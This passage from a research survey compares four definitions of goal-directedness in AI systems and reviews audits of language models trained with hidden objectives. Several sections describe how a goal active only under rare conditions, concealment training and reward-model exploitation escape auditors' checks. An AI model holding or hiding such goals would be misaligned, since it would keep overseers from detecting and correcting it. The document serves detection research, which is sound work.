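| Agents choose the best available policy after every change | The algorithm misses agents that adapt slowly or badly |
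| Agents always choose between equally good policies in the same way | Arbitrary switching looks like adaptation |
| Terminal edges lead only into the mechanisms of decisions | The algorithm labels other adaptive processes as decisions |
| The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way, and agents can respond | Some goals never show up in the experiments |

The first assumption rules out some realistic cases. If a robot assistant and its owner have exactly the same utility, the algorithm treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent that benefits only from how others respond to its policy. Suppose a shop fines a supplier for late deliveries and gives the money to charity. No individual fine benefits the shop, but the supplier delivers on time because it knows the shop's policy. The algorithm would not identify the fines as the shop's decisions.

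An examiner who wants to rule out goals doesn't need the whole theorem, because missing a goal is more dangerous than a false alarm, which leads only to further investigation. Kenton and colleagues give four conditions under which the algorithm will find a decision, though it may also produce false alarms. The model has to include what the system wants or something that leads to it. That variable has to matter enough to the system to shape its policy. The experimenter has to be able to make a change under which a different policy would serve the system's goal better, and the system has to be able to respond to that change. The examiner can partly check the last condition by testing whether the system has understood the change, but the other three depend on what the system wants, which the examiner doesn't know.

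## Systems on which the definitions give different verdicts

A person hurrying to catch a train has a goal under all four definitions. The goal predicts which way they run, they consistently prefer catching the train to missing it, they compare routes in their head, and they would change route if they learned a bridge was closed. The definitions give different verdicts on the seven systems below, and some verdicts depend on choices the examiner makes, such as which outcomes to measure. The behavioural verdicts come from MEG, except where Orseau and colleagues' method gives a different verdict.

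### A rock and a thermostat

Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that blocks a pipe by chance. It has no choices to rank, doesn't search for anything and wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it has no goal under three of the definitions. Under the behavioural definition, the verdict depends on how the examiner models the rock. If the examiner assumes the rock could only have had one size, there is nothing to predict, and its MEG is ln 1 = 0. If the examiner instead treats its size as a choice among ten, only one of which blocks the pipe, "it wants to block the pipe" predicts the size perfectly, and the MEG is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, the maximum for such a choice. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise Orseau and colleagues' method, because an examiner who considers only what a system actually does can mistake a lucky fit for a goal.

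A thermostat set to 20 °C switches a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. It has a goal under MEG, because "It wants the room to be at 20 °C" predicts this behavior much better than chance, but it is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues' method. It also has a goal under the utility-coherence definition, because its choices fit a ranking in which temperatures closer to 20 °C are better. Even a thermostat with crossed wires would fit some ranking, because at each temperature the only options are a slightly warmer room and a slightly cooler one, and such choices can't form a cycle. Under the internal-search definition, the thermostat has no goal, because it applies one rule without comparing options.

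The causal-intervention verdict depends on what counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together would adapt and count as an agent. By the same reasoning, a rock and the plumber who chose it would together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires including the process that created a system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

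Other researchers leave out how a system came to exist. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (decision problems in which part of the situation is hidden), call a system an agent if an observer can consistently read its internal states as beliefs about the hidden part, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs and some goal. Their test depends only on the system itself, so two identical thermostats get the same verdict even if a designer made one and a freak accident produced the other. Anyone examining a trained network must also choose whether to consider its origin, because training shapes the network as a designer shapes a thermostat.

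### A lookup table copied from a planner

Suppose a planning program works out the best action for every situation a delivery robot could face, and an engineer copies the answers into a table. The robot then looks up each action in the table. It behaves exactly as it would if the planner were controlling it, so the robot and the planner have the same goal under the behavioural and utility-coherence definitions. Under the internal-search definition, only the planner has a goal, because the search ended before the robot set off.

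If someone reverses the robot's motors, the table stays the same and the robot drives the wrong way. Under the causal-intervention definition, the table is therefore not an agent, although the planner and the table together are. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on networks with frozen weights. But if the planner had prepared entries for the message "motors reversed", the robot would adapt when it received that message, and the verdict would depend on how the examiner labels the message.

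The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table to argue that behaviour can't settle whether a machine is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. The list is finite because a typist can type only so much in an hour. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its replies came from the programmers.

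One objection is that people design every machine, so by this argument no machine could be intelligent. Block replies that a machine with its own general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent, whereas this one only repeats lines somebody else thought of. Block also denies that the argument favours human ways of thinking. Martians might process information very differently from people and still be intelligent, and the argument rules out only processes like the table's. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters here, not that of its internal processes.

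If Block's argument also holds for goals, it counts against the behavioural definition and supports the internal-search definition. But having no goal wouldn't make the table safe. If the planner had aimed to hoard electricity, the robot would hoard it just as effectively in every situation the table covers.

Complete tables are also impractical. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) notes that even a well-compressed table grows with its number of entries, so a large enough table needs a longer program than one that calculates the answers. A table covering every combination of 100 yes-or-no observations would need about 10³⁰ entries. A network that handles so many situations has to use rules that each cover many of them.

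Such rules need not involve search. Biehl and Virgo describe a machine that stores one number between 0 and 1 and updates it by a fixed formula after each observation. It takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Its actions are optimal for a particular decision problem with a hidden state, although it never compares options.

### A theorem prover and a booking agent

A theorem prover searches through sequences of logical steps for one that ends in the statement it has to prove, so it has a goal under the internal-search definition. Under the other three definitions, the verdict depends on which outcome the examiner considers. If the outcome is whether the program finds a proof, it has a goal under all three. The examiner can predict its steps by assuming that it wants a proof, it consistently selects successful proofs over failed ones, and it would take different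 steps if someone gave it different rules of logic. If the outcome is something in the outside world, such as a company's profits, it doesn't have a goal under any of the three.

The behavioural test can give the wrong answer here. Suppose every proof so far has happened to raise the company's profits. "It wants the company to profit" then predicts the prover's steps as well as "it wants to find proofs". The examiner can distinguish these explanations by asking for a proof that would harm the company, such as a proof that one of its products is insecure. A prover with no aims in the outside world would search for that proof as hard as for any other.

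A system can also pursue different things at different times. A hypothetical AI booking agent sends every customer who writes in the morning to Oslo and everyone who writes in the afternoon to Rome, whatever they asked for. It searches timetables for the best route and changes its route if it learns that a train now goes elsewhere. It therefore has a goal under the internal-search and causal-intervention definitions.

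If the examiner records only destinations, and as many customers write in the morning as in the afternoon, the agent chooses Oslo over Rome half the time, so its choices show no ranking and its MEG is zero. If the examiner also records the time of day, a utility function can reward Oslo in the morning and Rome in the afternoon, and MEG rises to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per booking. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about systems that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness is fully visible only if the measured variables include the instruction. The examiner could also make the agent's preferences coherent by counting "Oslo in the morning" and "Oslo in the afternoon" as different outcomes, but enough distinctions of this kind would make any behaviour coherent.

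### A goal that appears only under a rare condition

Two further systems matter most for judging a predictor. The first is a predictor that skews its forecasts to raise the price of copper, but only when a particular mining company is close to bankruptcy. Suppose one question in 10,000 meets this condition. If an examiner asks 1,000 random questions, the chance that none of them meets it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The examiner would need to ask about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

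Checks based on the four definitions can all miss this goal. On ordinary questions, the forecasts are honest and show no preference about the price of copper. They also stay the same when the examiner changes what traders will do with them. If the predictor searches for ways to raise the price only under the rare condition, its activations on ordinary questions won't contain the search. Agreement between the checks is then not good evidence that the predictor lacks the goal, because they all used only ordinary questions.

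More thorough testing would help with some definitions more than others. The causal-intervention definition depends on whether the predictor would adapt, so an examiner who could test every situation would find the goal. An examiner who fully understood the network's weights would also find the search, although that is much harder than reading activations. Even testing every situation isn't enough with MEG, because MEG averages over all questions. Suppose each forecast is either high or low, and a utility function perfectly predicts the skewed ones. This adds only 0.69 / 10,000 = 0.00007 to the score. The examiner could calculate MEG separately for the rare condition, but would first have to know the condition.

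Biehl and Virgo's approach has a similar gap. An observer's interpretation of a system includes assumptions about which inputs are possible. If the system receives an input that the interpretation treats as impossible, it can do anything and still fit the interpretation. An observer's interpretation of a predictor as a pure reasoner could therefore be mathematically consistent without covering what the predictor does when the mining company is failing.

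### A predictor that models a planner

The other important system is a predictor that plans in order to predict someone who plans. Suppose people ask it which move a chess champion made at some point in a finished game. A good way to answer is to work out which moves would have helped the champion win. The network searches through possible moves and scores them by how likely they are to win, so it seems to meet the internal-search definition. But winning was the champion's goal, and the predictor may use the search only to estimate how likely the champion was to play each move.

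Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-objective as the criterion a network uses to select between its own possible outputs, and they warn against thinking of a mesa-optimiser as a separate agent inside the network. The search ranks the champion's moves by their chance of winning, but the predictor outputs probabilities, and it doesn't choose them to help anybody win. On a strict reading of this definition, winning is not the predictor's objective.

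The behavioural and utility-coherence verdicts depend on which questions the examiner asks. If all the questions are about champions, "it wants to win at chess" predicts the moves to which the predictor assigns high probability. But the same predictor should predict blunders from a beginner and losing moves from a parent who is letting a child win, and no single preference about who wins fits all of these answers.

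The causal-intervention definition most clearly separates the goal of predicting the champion's moves from the goal of winning. If the examiner asks about a version of chess in which stalemate counts as a win, the predicted moves should change, because the champion would have played differently. The examiner can then restore the original game and change the effects of the prediction, for instance by saying that the champion will receive a prize if the predictor gives a certain move a high probability. The game is already over, so the prize doesn't change the correct prediction. If the probability changes anyway, the predictor may have taken on the champion's interests or have some other aim. If it stays the same after several such changes, that is evidence that the search is used only for prediction.

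Block describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Jones looks like a genius because he is using the grandmasters' skill. The predictor similarly displays a goal that belongs to someone else. Unlike Jones, it computes the moves itself, so the network has the ability to plan, and other software could use that ability. If a program played whatever move the predictor expected from a champion, the program and the predictor together would play to win.

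Kenton and colleagues analyse a reinforcement learning system in which a critic, which aims only to estimate rewards accurately, advises an actor, which chooses the actions. An apparently reasonable diagram that treats the critic as the only agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings, when the two parts together are. A finding that a predictor has no goals therefore doesn't extend to a larger system that acts on its answers.

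### The verdicts compared

| System | Behavioural | Utility-coherence | Internal-search | Causal-intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No, unless its size counts as a choice | No | No | No, unless the system includes a person who chose it |
| Thermostat | Yes compared with chance, borderline compared with a mechanical rule | Yes, but it could hardly fail | No | No alone, yes with its designers |
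| Lookup table | Yes | Yes | No | No alone, yes with the planner |
| Theorem prover | Yes for proofs, no for the outside world | Yes for proofs, no for the outside world | Yes | Yes for proofs, no for the outside world |
| Booking agent | Yes, if the examiner records the time of day | No, unless the examiner separates morning and afternoon | Yes | Yes |
| Predictor with a rarely active goal | Barely, even if the tests include the condition | Only if the tests include the condition | Yes, but activations show it only under the condition | Yes, but only tests under the condition show it |
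| Predictor that models a planner | Only the modelled person's goal | Only the modelled person's goal | Yes on a loose reading, no on a strict one | No |

No definition implies another. For each implication, the next table gives a system for which it fails and, where there is a simple one, a condition under which it holds.

| A goal under this definition | implies a goal under this one | if | Counterexample |
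|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Utility-coherence | One ranking predicts its choices in every context | Booking agent |
| Behavioural | Internal-search | No simple condition | Lookup table |
| Behavioural | Causal-intervention | The goal still predicts its actions after their effects change | Lookup table |
| Utility-coherence | Behavioural | Its choices bring about the outcomes it ranks | Chatbot that answers surveys consistently but acts at random |
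| Utility-coherence | Internal-search | No simple condition | Lookup table |
| Utility-coherence | Causal-intervention | It still gets the outcomes it ranks highest after the effects change | Lookup table |
| Internal-search | Behavioural | The search controls its actions, and the examiner measures what it aims for | Theorem prover, if the examiner measures only profits |
| Internal-search | Utility-coherence | The search controls its choices, with the same objective in every context | Booking agent |
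| Internal-search | Causal-intervention | The search controls its actions and uses current information about their effects | Robot that plans with an outdated map |
| Causal-intervention | Behavioural | The examiner measures everything it adapts for | Booking agent, if the examiner ignores the time of day |
| Causal-intervention | Utility-coherence | It adapts for the same outcomes in every context | Booking agent |
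| Causal-intervention | Internal-search | No simple condition | Self-correcting thermostat |

The self-correcting thermostat has one extra rule, which swaps "on" and "off" if the room has moved away from 20 °C for an hour. It would adapt if someone turned its heater into a cooler, but it never compares options internally. The robot with the outdated map searches for a good route every time, but if nobody can update its map, it will keep planning to drive through a new wall.

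If a system has a coherent ranking of outcomes and always picks the higher-ranked of two, its MEG is above zero. This is because a utility function that follows the ranking, with a positive β, gives each of the system's choices a probability above one half, while random guessing gives each exactly one half.

An examiner can also use these implications to find evidence against some goals. Suppose tests have shown that a predictor understands what people will do with its answers. If a search that used this information controlled the answers, they would change whenever different answers served the search's objective better. The examiner can therefore change the situation so that different answers would serve a particular objective better. If the predictor still gives the same answers, that is evidence against a search for that objective, at least in the situations tested.

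### Counterparts among trained networks

Some of these systems have close counterparts among trained networks, although critics could object that the systems themselves are artificial and that nobody needs to check a rock for goals. Most networks keep the same weights after training, just as the lookup table keeps the same entries. AlphaGo's move-proposing network could be a compact version of the table, unless it has learned to look ahead as Leela's network has. Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line resemble the theorem prover, because the outcome they plan for exists only in the text.

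GPT-4o is a looser match for the booking agent. Its apparent trade-offs between lives changed with the wording of the questions, but survey answers don't show that the model strongly pursues different outcomes in different contexts.

Of the systems in this section, the predictor that models a planner most closely resembles existing AI systems. Leela's network seems to have learned to look ahead because this helped it imitate the results of a search, and language models can answer as politicians with very different preferences. In both cases, training a network to predict what a planner or a person would choose made it able to reproduce goal-directed choices.

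It is harder to find clear examples of a goal that is inactive until a rare condition arises. The CoinRun agents come fairly close, because only moving the coin revealed that they weren't pursuing it, but they had been running to the right all along. Arghal and colleagues cite work on models that behave well for strategic reasons or underperform on purpose, which could hide a goal in a similar way. In early 2026, however, they described the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal. The shortage of clear examples is only weak evidence that such goals are rare, because an examiner is unlikely to notice one until its condition arises.

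## Where the definitions disagree in trained networks

No published study appears to have applied all four definitions to one trained network. Several have applied two or three, and the results sometimes differ for the same model. For example, a model may rank outcomes very consistently but work no harder for the ones it ranks highest. The definitions could be picking out different properties, as they did for the lookup table and the booking agent. It could also be that one of the measurements was poor, or that the model couldn't achieve what it was aiming for.

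### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, on square grids written as text, with one symbol per square. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, with six wall densities ranging from an open floor to a maze without loops. The model saw the whole grid and chose one step at a time. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

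A step counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route to the goal square. The share of correct steps fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal. Under the behavioural definition, these results are good evidence that the model had the goal stated in its prompt and pursued it less well as the task became harder.

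The detours to a useless key complicate that verdict. The model always fetched the key when there was a door to open, and seldom did once the door was gone. Removing the door comes close to a causal-intervention test because it made the key useless, and the model mostly adapted. But when two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations the model had before it began to reason in writing. A small neural network probe got about 70% of squares right, and 75.7% in 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, got 39.1% right in the same grids. The information was therefore present, but extracting it took more than a weighted sum. The decoded maps often showed the goal in several neighbouring squares, although the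 best single guess was on average less than two squares off.

### Wrong moves that fit the decoded map

A model with an inaccurate map of the grid could make wrong moves even while heading straight for the goal's location on that map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues found the shortest routes on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

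A map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right. Suppose the goal is up and to the right on an open floor, so that moving down is wrong. If a useless map put the goal in a random diagonal direction, moving down would be right on that map half the time. In a corridor, a map that put the goal at a random end would also make half of the wrong moves look right. The real maps were much better than this, so the rate expected by chance is probably lower than 50%, but nobody knows how much lower. Researchers could estimate it by giving each map the errors from another grid of the same size and density, then counting how many wrong moves still looked right.

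Arghal and colleagues don't report such a baseline, but their appendix gives the reverse figure, the share of moves wrong on the map that were right in the real grid. In 15-by-15 grids, 21.3% of moves were wrong in the real grid, and 60.1% of those were right on the map, so 12.8% of all moves were right only on the map. On the map, 21.5% of moves were wrong, and 61.1% of those were right in the real grid, so 13.1% of all moves were right only in the real grid. When the two grids disagreed, the model therefore followed each about equally often. In 7-by-7 grids, 1.3% of moves were right only on the map and 8.6% only in the real grid.

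If the decoded map accurately copied the model's own representation of the grid, the model should have followed the map when it conflicted with the real grid. In small grids the model usually followed the real grid, so most of the map's errors there probably came from the probe. In large grids the model's representation may well have been imprecise, but without the baseline, the 57.9% doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes this explains.

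### Reading a map and using it

Arghal and colleagues used activation patching in 7-by-7 grids to test whether the model used the map to choose its moves. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the goal or of the model's marker, so that no move was right in both, and copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once changed it, but only at the symbols describing the grid or at the last point before the model answered.

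The successful patches reveal little about the map. Copying every layer at the grid symbols has much the same effect as showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer transfers a decision that the other run has already made. The failed patches are ambiguous too. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many layers, so changing one isn't enough. Another possibility is that the model doesn't need the copy of the map that the probe reads, because it can reread the grid while it reasons. The researchers who studied Sokoban networks, by contrast, could reroute the player by editing the plans their probes had found.

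Evidence of planning is also incomplete. Another probe, used to predict all of the model's coming moves at once, got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases. Picking each move at random would succeed in only 0.1% of cases, but routes often continue in a straight line. If each step repeated the last one 70% of the time, guessing a single direction for all five would succeed in 0.25 × 0.7⁴ = 6% of cases. The researchers also didn't check whether the model compared alternative routes, so the verdict on this model is still open under the internal-search definition.

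### Stated preferences and action

Arghal and colleagues didn't test utility coherence. Other researchers have asked whether the consistent rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found predict anything else models do.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models about 72 possible recipients of donations. The models put the recipients in nearly the same order whether they compared them in pairs or ranked them in a list (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). In separate conversations, they advised users to donate to the recipients they had preferred (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). They also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. Preferences therefore predicted behaviour, but the behaviour tested was close to stating a preference, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are very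 similar questions.

The link was much weaker when a preference could affect only how well a model did its task. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. In the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the least and most preferred recipients. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect in any model.

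They warn that the tests on longer tasks could have missed a small effect. In the larger set, each model attempted 53 tasks five times for each of its five favourite recipients and each of its five least favourite, which gave 1,325 attempts for each group. If about half of the attempts succeeded, chance could produce a difference of nearly four percentage points between the groups. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected an effect as small as the one on reading questions.

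Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, included controls for this kind of problem. They fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, the researchers promised that if the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three language models judged the texts in pairs without seeing the promises.

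| First text in each pair | Second text | How often the first won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a highly ranked outcome | Promise of a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Promise of a highly ranked outcome | Ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | Same prompt without the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Promise of a harmful outcome | No promised outcome | 40.5% |

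The appeal to effort shows that the models could improve and that the judges could notice when they did. The promises made no detectable difference, and the 95% confidence interval for the first comparison (48.7% to 53.6%) rules out all but a small effect. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change this result.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent rankings need not act as incentives, so an alarming ranking isn't necessarily dangerous. But the models wrote worse when winning would cause harm, which is a reason for caution. Perhaps they had only learned to respond badly to harmful requests, but the stakes still affected their work. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even the low-ranked options were good ones, such as saving the lives of a less favoured group or species. The study is therefore better evidence about preferences between good outcomes than about outcomes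 a model would try to prevent.

Preferences seem to matter more when the choice concerns the model's own work. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, the models picked shorter tasks than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who will receive the money. Slama and colleagues found no such effect on success, but both findings could be true, because a model could give up sooner on hopeless attempts without solving fewer tasks.

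A poor match between questions and behaviour may explain some of the other gaps. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies relied on broad personality traits, which are weak predictors of specific actions even in people. They compare these traits with questions about whether someone intends to do a particular thing, which predict human behaviour much better. But even closely matched questions can fail to predict behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 24 sets of values to act out and measured the same preferences with standard choice tasks and in situations where the result depended on other players. The choice tasks didn't consistently account for how the models played.

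The verdict may also depend on whose preferences a test measures. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that predicts which tasks two models will choose. The probe gave harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones, but the order reversed when the model was playing an evil character. The network seems to represent what the current character would favour, much as a predictor can represent a chess champion's aims without sharing them.

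### Audits of models with hidden objectives

In the preference studies, nobody knows what the models really want, or whether they want anything. Audits of specially trained models avoid this problem because the people who trained them know the right answer.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was given the objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal its reason for doing so.

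Their definition is behavioural. A model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing that objective in many settings, including new ones. One of their tests also resembles a causal intervention. They gave the model several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered error in reward models, and asked about a different article. The model exploited the new error more often than it copied tastes that similar articles attributed to other groups, such as mathematicians. We would not expect this difference if the model had only acquired 47 habits.

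Four teams then tried to identify the model's objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded. One researcher took 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can often interpret. A team that agreed not to use this tool took six hours. The team wrote the opening words of the model's supposed private notes, let the model continue, and searched the training data for the suspicious terms that came up. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed after its members had worked a combined total of more than 70 hours.

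The fastest result was weaker evidence for looking inside the network than it first seemed. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary text search, which doesn't use the model, would have returned one of the invented documents as its 20th result for the sentence the researcher had fed to the model. But the autoencoder also found relevant features when the researchers gave it examples of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, and text search usually failed on those examples.

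Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator in *AuditBench* so that they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave the investigator ten guesses per attempt. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many different opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

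Tools that read or alter activations helped less, and the benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only mild training against confessing. With stronger training against confessing, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success on such models carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. Training a narrow behaviour into a model can leave unusually clear traces.

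One hidden behaviour resembles the goal that appears only under a rare condition. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that work on activations helped, and several of them read activations only from a fixed set of 50 general questions. A tool that had the model write the user's messages as well as its own led to the right answer in at least 14 of 16 attempts on each of two models. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how it treated them.

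Audits can also find goals that aren't there. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) warns its auditors that under some prompts, a model with no hidden behaviour will invent a goal. Invented goals tend to be vague and change from one answer to the next, whereas a model with a real hidden behaviour tends to name the same behaviour repeatedly.

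### Sorting the causes of a disagreement

When two checks disagree about a model, an examiner can first test each check against itself. Slama and colleagues did this by measuring preferences in two ways. The correlation between two versions of the same measurement is called its reliability, and random error weakens the correlation between different measurements by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

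If preferences have a reliability of 0.91 and performance has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.54. With enough observations, random error of this size would weaken a strong link but not hide it. The formula doesn't cover systematic errors, such as a probe that always misclassifies one kind of square. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives an example of systematic error, in which language models trained to describe another model's activations became unable to report particular concepts.

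A check that finds nothing also needs a positive control, a case where the examiner knows there is something to find. Zhou and Ackerman's appeal to effort and every model with a planted objective are positive controls. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used three planted objectives, including the promotion of a fictional dessert, and its method found activation features that identified them. A positive control shows only that a check can find goals like the planted one.

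Lack of ability is easiest to recognise when the examiner can make the task easier without changing the goal. Arghal and colleagues first tried grids in which the model had to discover the layout as it moved. The model walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, also went back to known dead ends. The researchers couldn't tell incompetence from indifference, so they switched to fully visible grids. Everitt and colleagues approached the same problem by measuring a model's abilities separately.

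If a disagreement survives all this, the definitions are probably measuring different things. The table applies these tests to the main disagreements so far.

| Disagreement | Likeliest cause | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| In small grids, moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map | Measurement error in the probe | A second kind of probe, and a baseline with errors from other grids |
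| The model heads for the goal on open floors but often goes wrong in mazes | Lack of ability | Marking the shortest route and seeing whether the model follows it |
| Probes find a map, but changing one layer has no effect | Unclear: the map may be spread out or unused | Altering only the decoded map, across several layers |
| Donation advice follows preferences, but success on long tasks doesn't | Unclear: too few attempts to detect a small effect | Many more attempts, and a measure of persistence |
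| Models rank good outcomes consistently but don't write better for them | A real difference between the definitions | Newer models, and outcomes the model ranks as very bad |
| Tools that read activations miss favouritism towards some users | A test that never triggers the behaviour | Activations from conversations with those users |

Only one row shows a fairly clear disagreement between definitions, and even that depends on which outcomes the researchers offered. Most of the studies differ in the supposed goal as well as the definition. For example, one is about donations and another is about routes, so their results can't show how often the definitions would disagree about the same goal.

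GPT-OSS-20B in its grid would suit a study of all four definitions because Arghal and colleagues have already measured its behaviour. Researchers could test coherence by offering it pairs of differently marked squares and checking whether its choices form a ranking. They could test for search by checking whether its activations represent several routes and a score for each. For the causal-intervention definition, they could tell it that "up" now moves the marker down, confirm that it has understood, and see whether it still reaches the square it ranked highest.

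## Why checks that share a definition miss the same systems

Suppose a developer runs three behavioural tests on a predictor and none of them finds a goal. Because the tests share a definition of a goal, they miss the same systems, so three negative results are weaker evidence than they seem.

### The argument from shared blind spots

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every definition of a goal leaves out some kinds of goal-directedness.
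2. A check can't detect what its definition leaves out, except by luck.
3. Repeating or refining a check improves how well it detects what the definition counts, but doesn't change what the definition counts.
4. Therefore, if a system's goal falls in a definition's blind spot, checks built on that definition will miss it, however many there are and however good they are.

The lookup table supports the first premise because it hoards electricity exactly as its planner would, yet has no goal under the internal-search definition. Anyone who thinks this is the only correct definition will deny that the table has a goal, and will then have to say whether the hoarding matters.

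Examiners do sometimes close a gap by improving a check, but this doesn't contradict the third premise. For example, they might add the price of copper to the outcomes that MEG covers. That changes what counts as a goal, so they are then using a wider operational definition. Asking more questions about the old outcomes would not have closed the gap.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that one network in five has a hidden goal, that a definition covers 90% of hidden goals, and that each check built on it misses 20% of the goals it covers. Suppose also that the checks make these misses independently and never raise a false alarm. The chance that n checks all miss a hidden goal is:

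0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ

The probability that one check misses a hidden goal is 0.28. The probability that all three miss it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107. A developer who knew only the 28% miss rate of each check and treated the checks as independent would calculate 0.28³ = 0.022, about a fifth of the true figure.

If m is the chance that all the checks miss a hidden goal, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a network has one after passing them all:

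0.2 × m / (0.2 × m + 0.8)

| Checks passed | Chance that all miss a hidden goal | The same, if checks were independent | Chance that the network has a hidden goal | The same, if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 2.4% | 0.04% |

Extra checks help at first because they catch goals that a single check missed. But if the checks all share a definition, the chance of a hidden goal can't fall below 2.4%, however many there are and even if one of them is perfect.

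Now suppose the developer runs one check on each of two definitions. The second definition also covers 90% of hidden goals, and its check also misses 20% of those it covers. Let g be the share of hidden goals that escape both definitions. Then 0.1 − g escape only the first, 0.1 − g escape only the second, and both definitions cover the remaining 0.8 + g. The chance that both checks miss is:

g + 2 × (0.1 − g) × 0.2 + (0.8 + g) × 0.04 = 0.072 + 0.64g

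If the gaps in the two definitions are independent, g is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the chance that both checks miss a hidden goal is 0.078. If the gaps are identical, g is 0.1 and the chance is 0.136, the same as for two checks on one definition. Two checks on different definitions miss fewer hidden goals than three checks on a single definition if fewer than 5.5% of hidden goals escape both definitions, so the gaps can overlap by about half.

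A developer running three checks on the first definition could move one to the second. This lowers the chance of missing a hidden goal from 0.107 to 0.038 if the two definitions have independent gaps, and leaves it unchanged if their gaps are identical. On these assumptions, the move never raises the chance of a miss. In practice it could, because the second definition might cover fewer goals or have worse checks.

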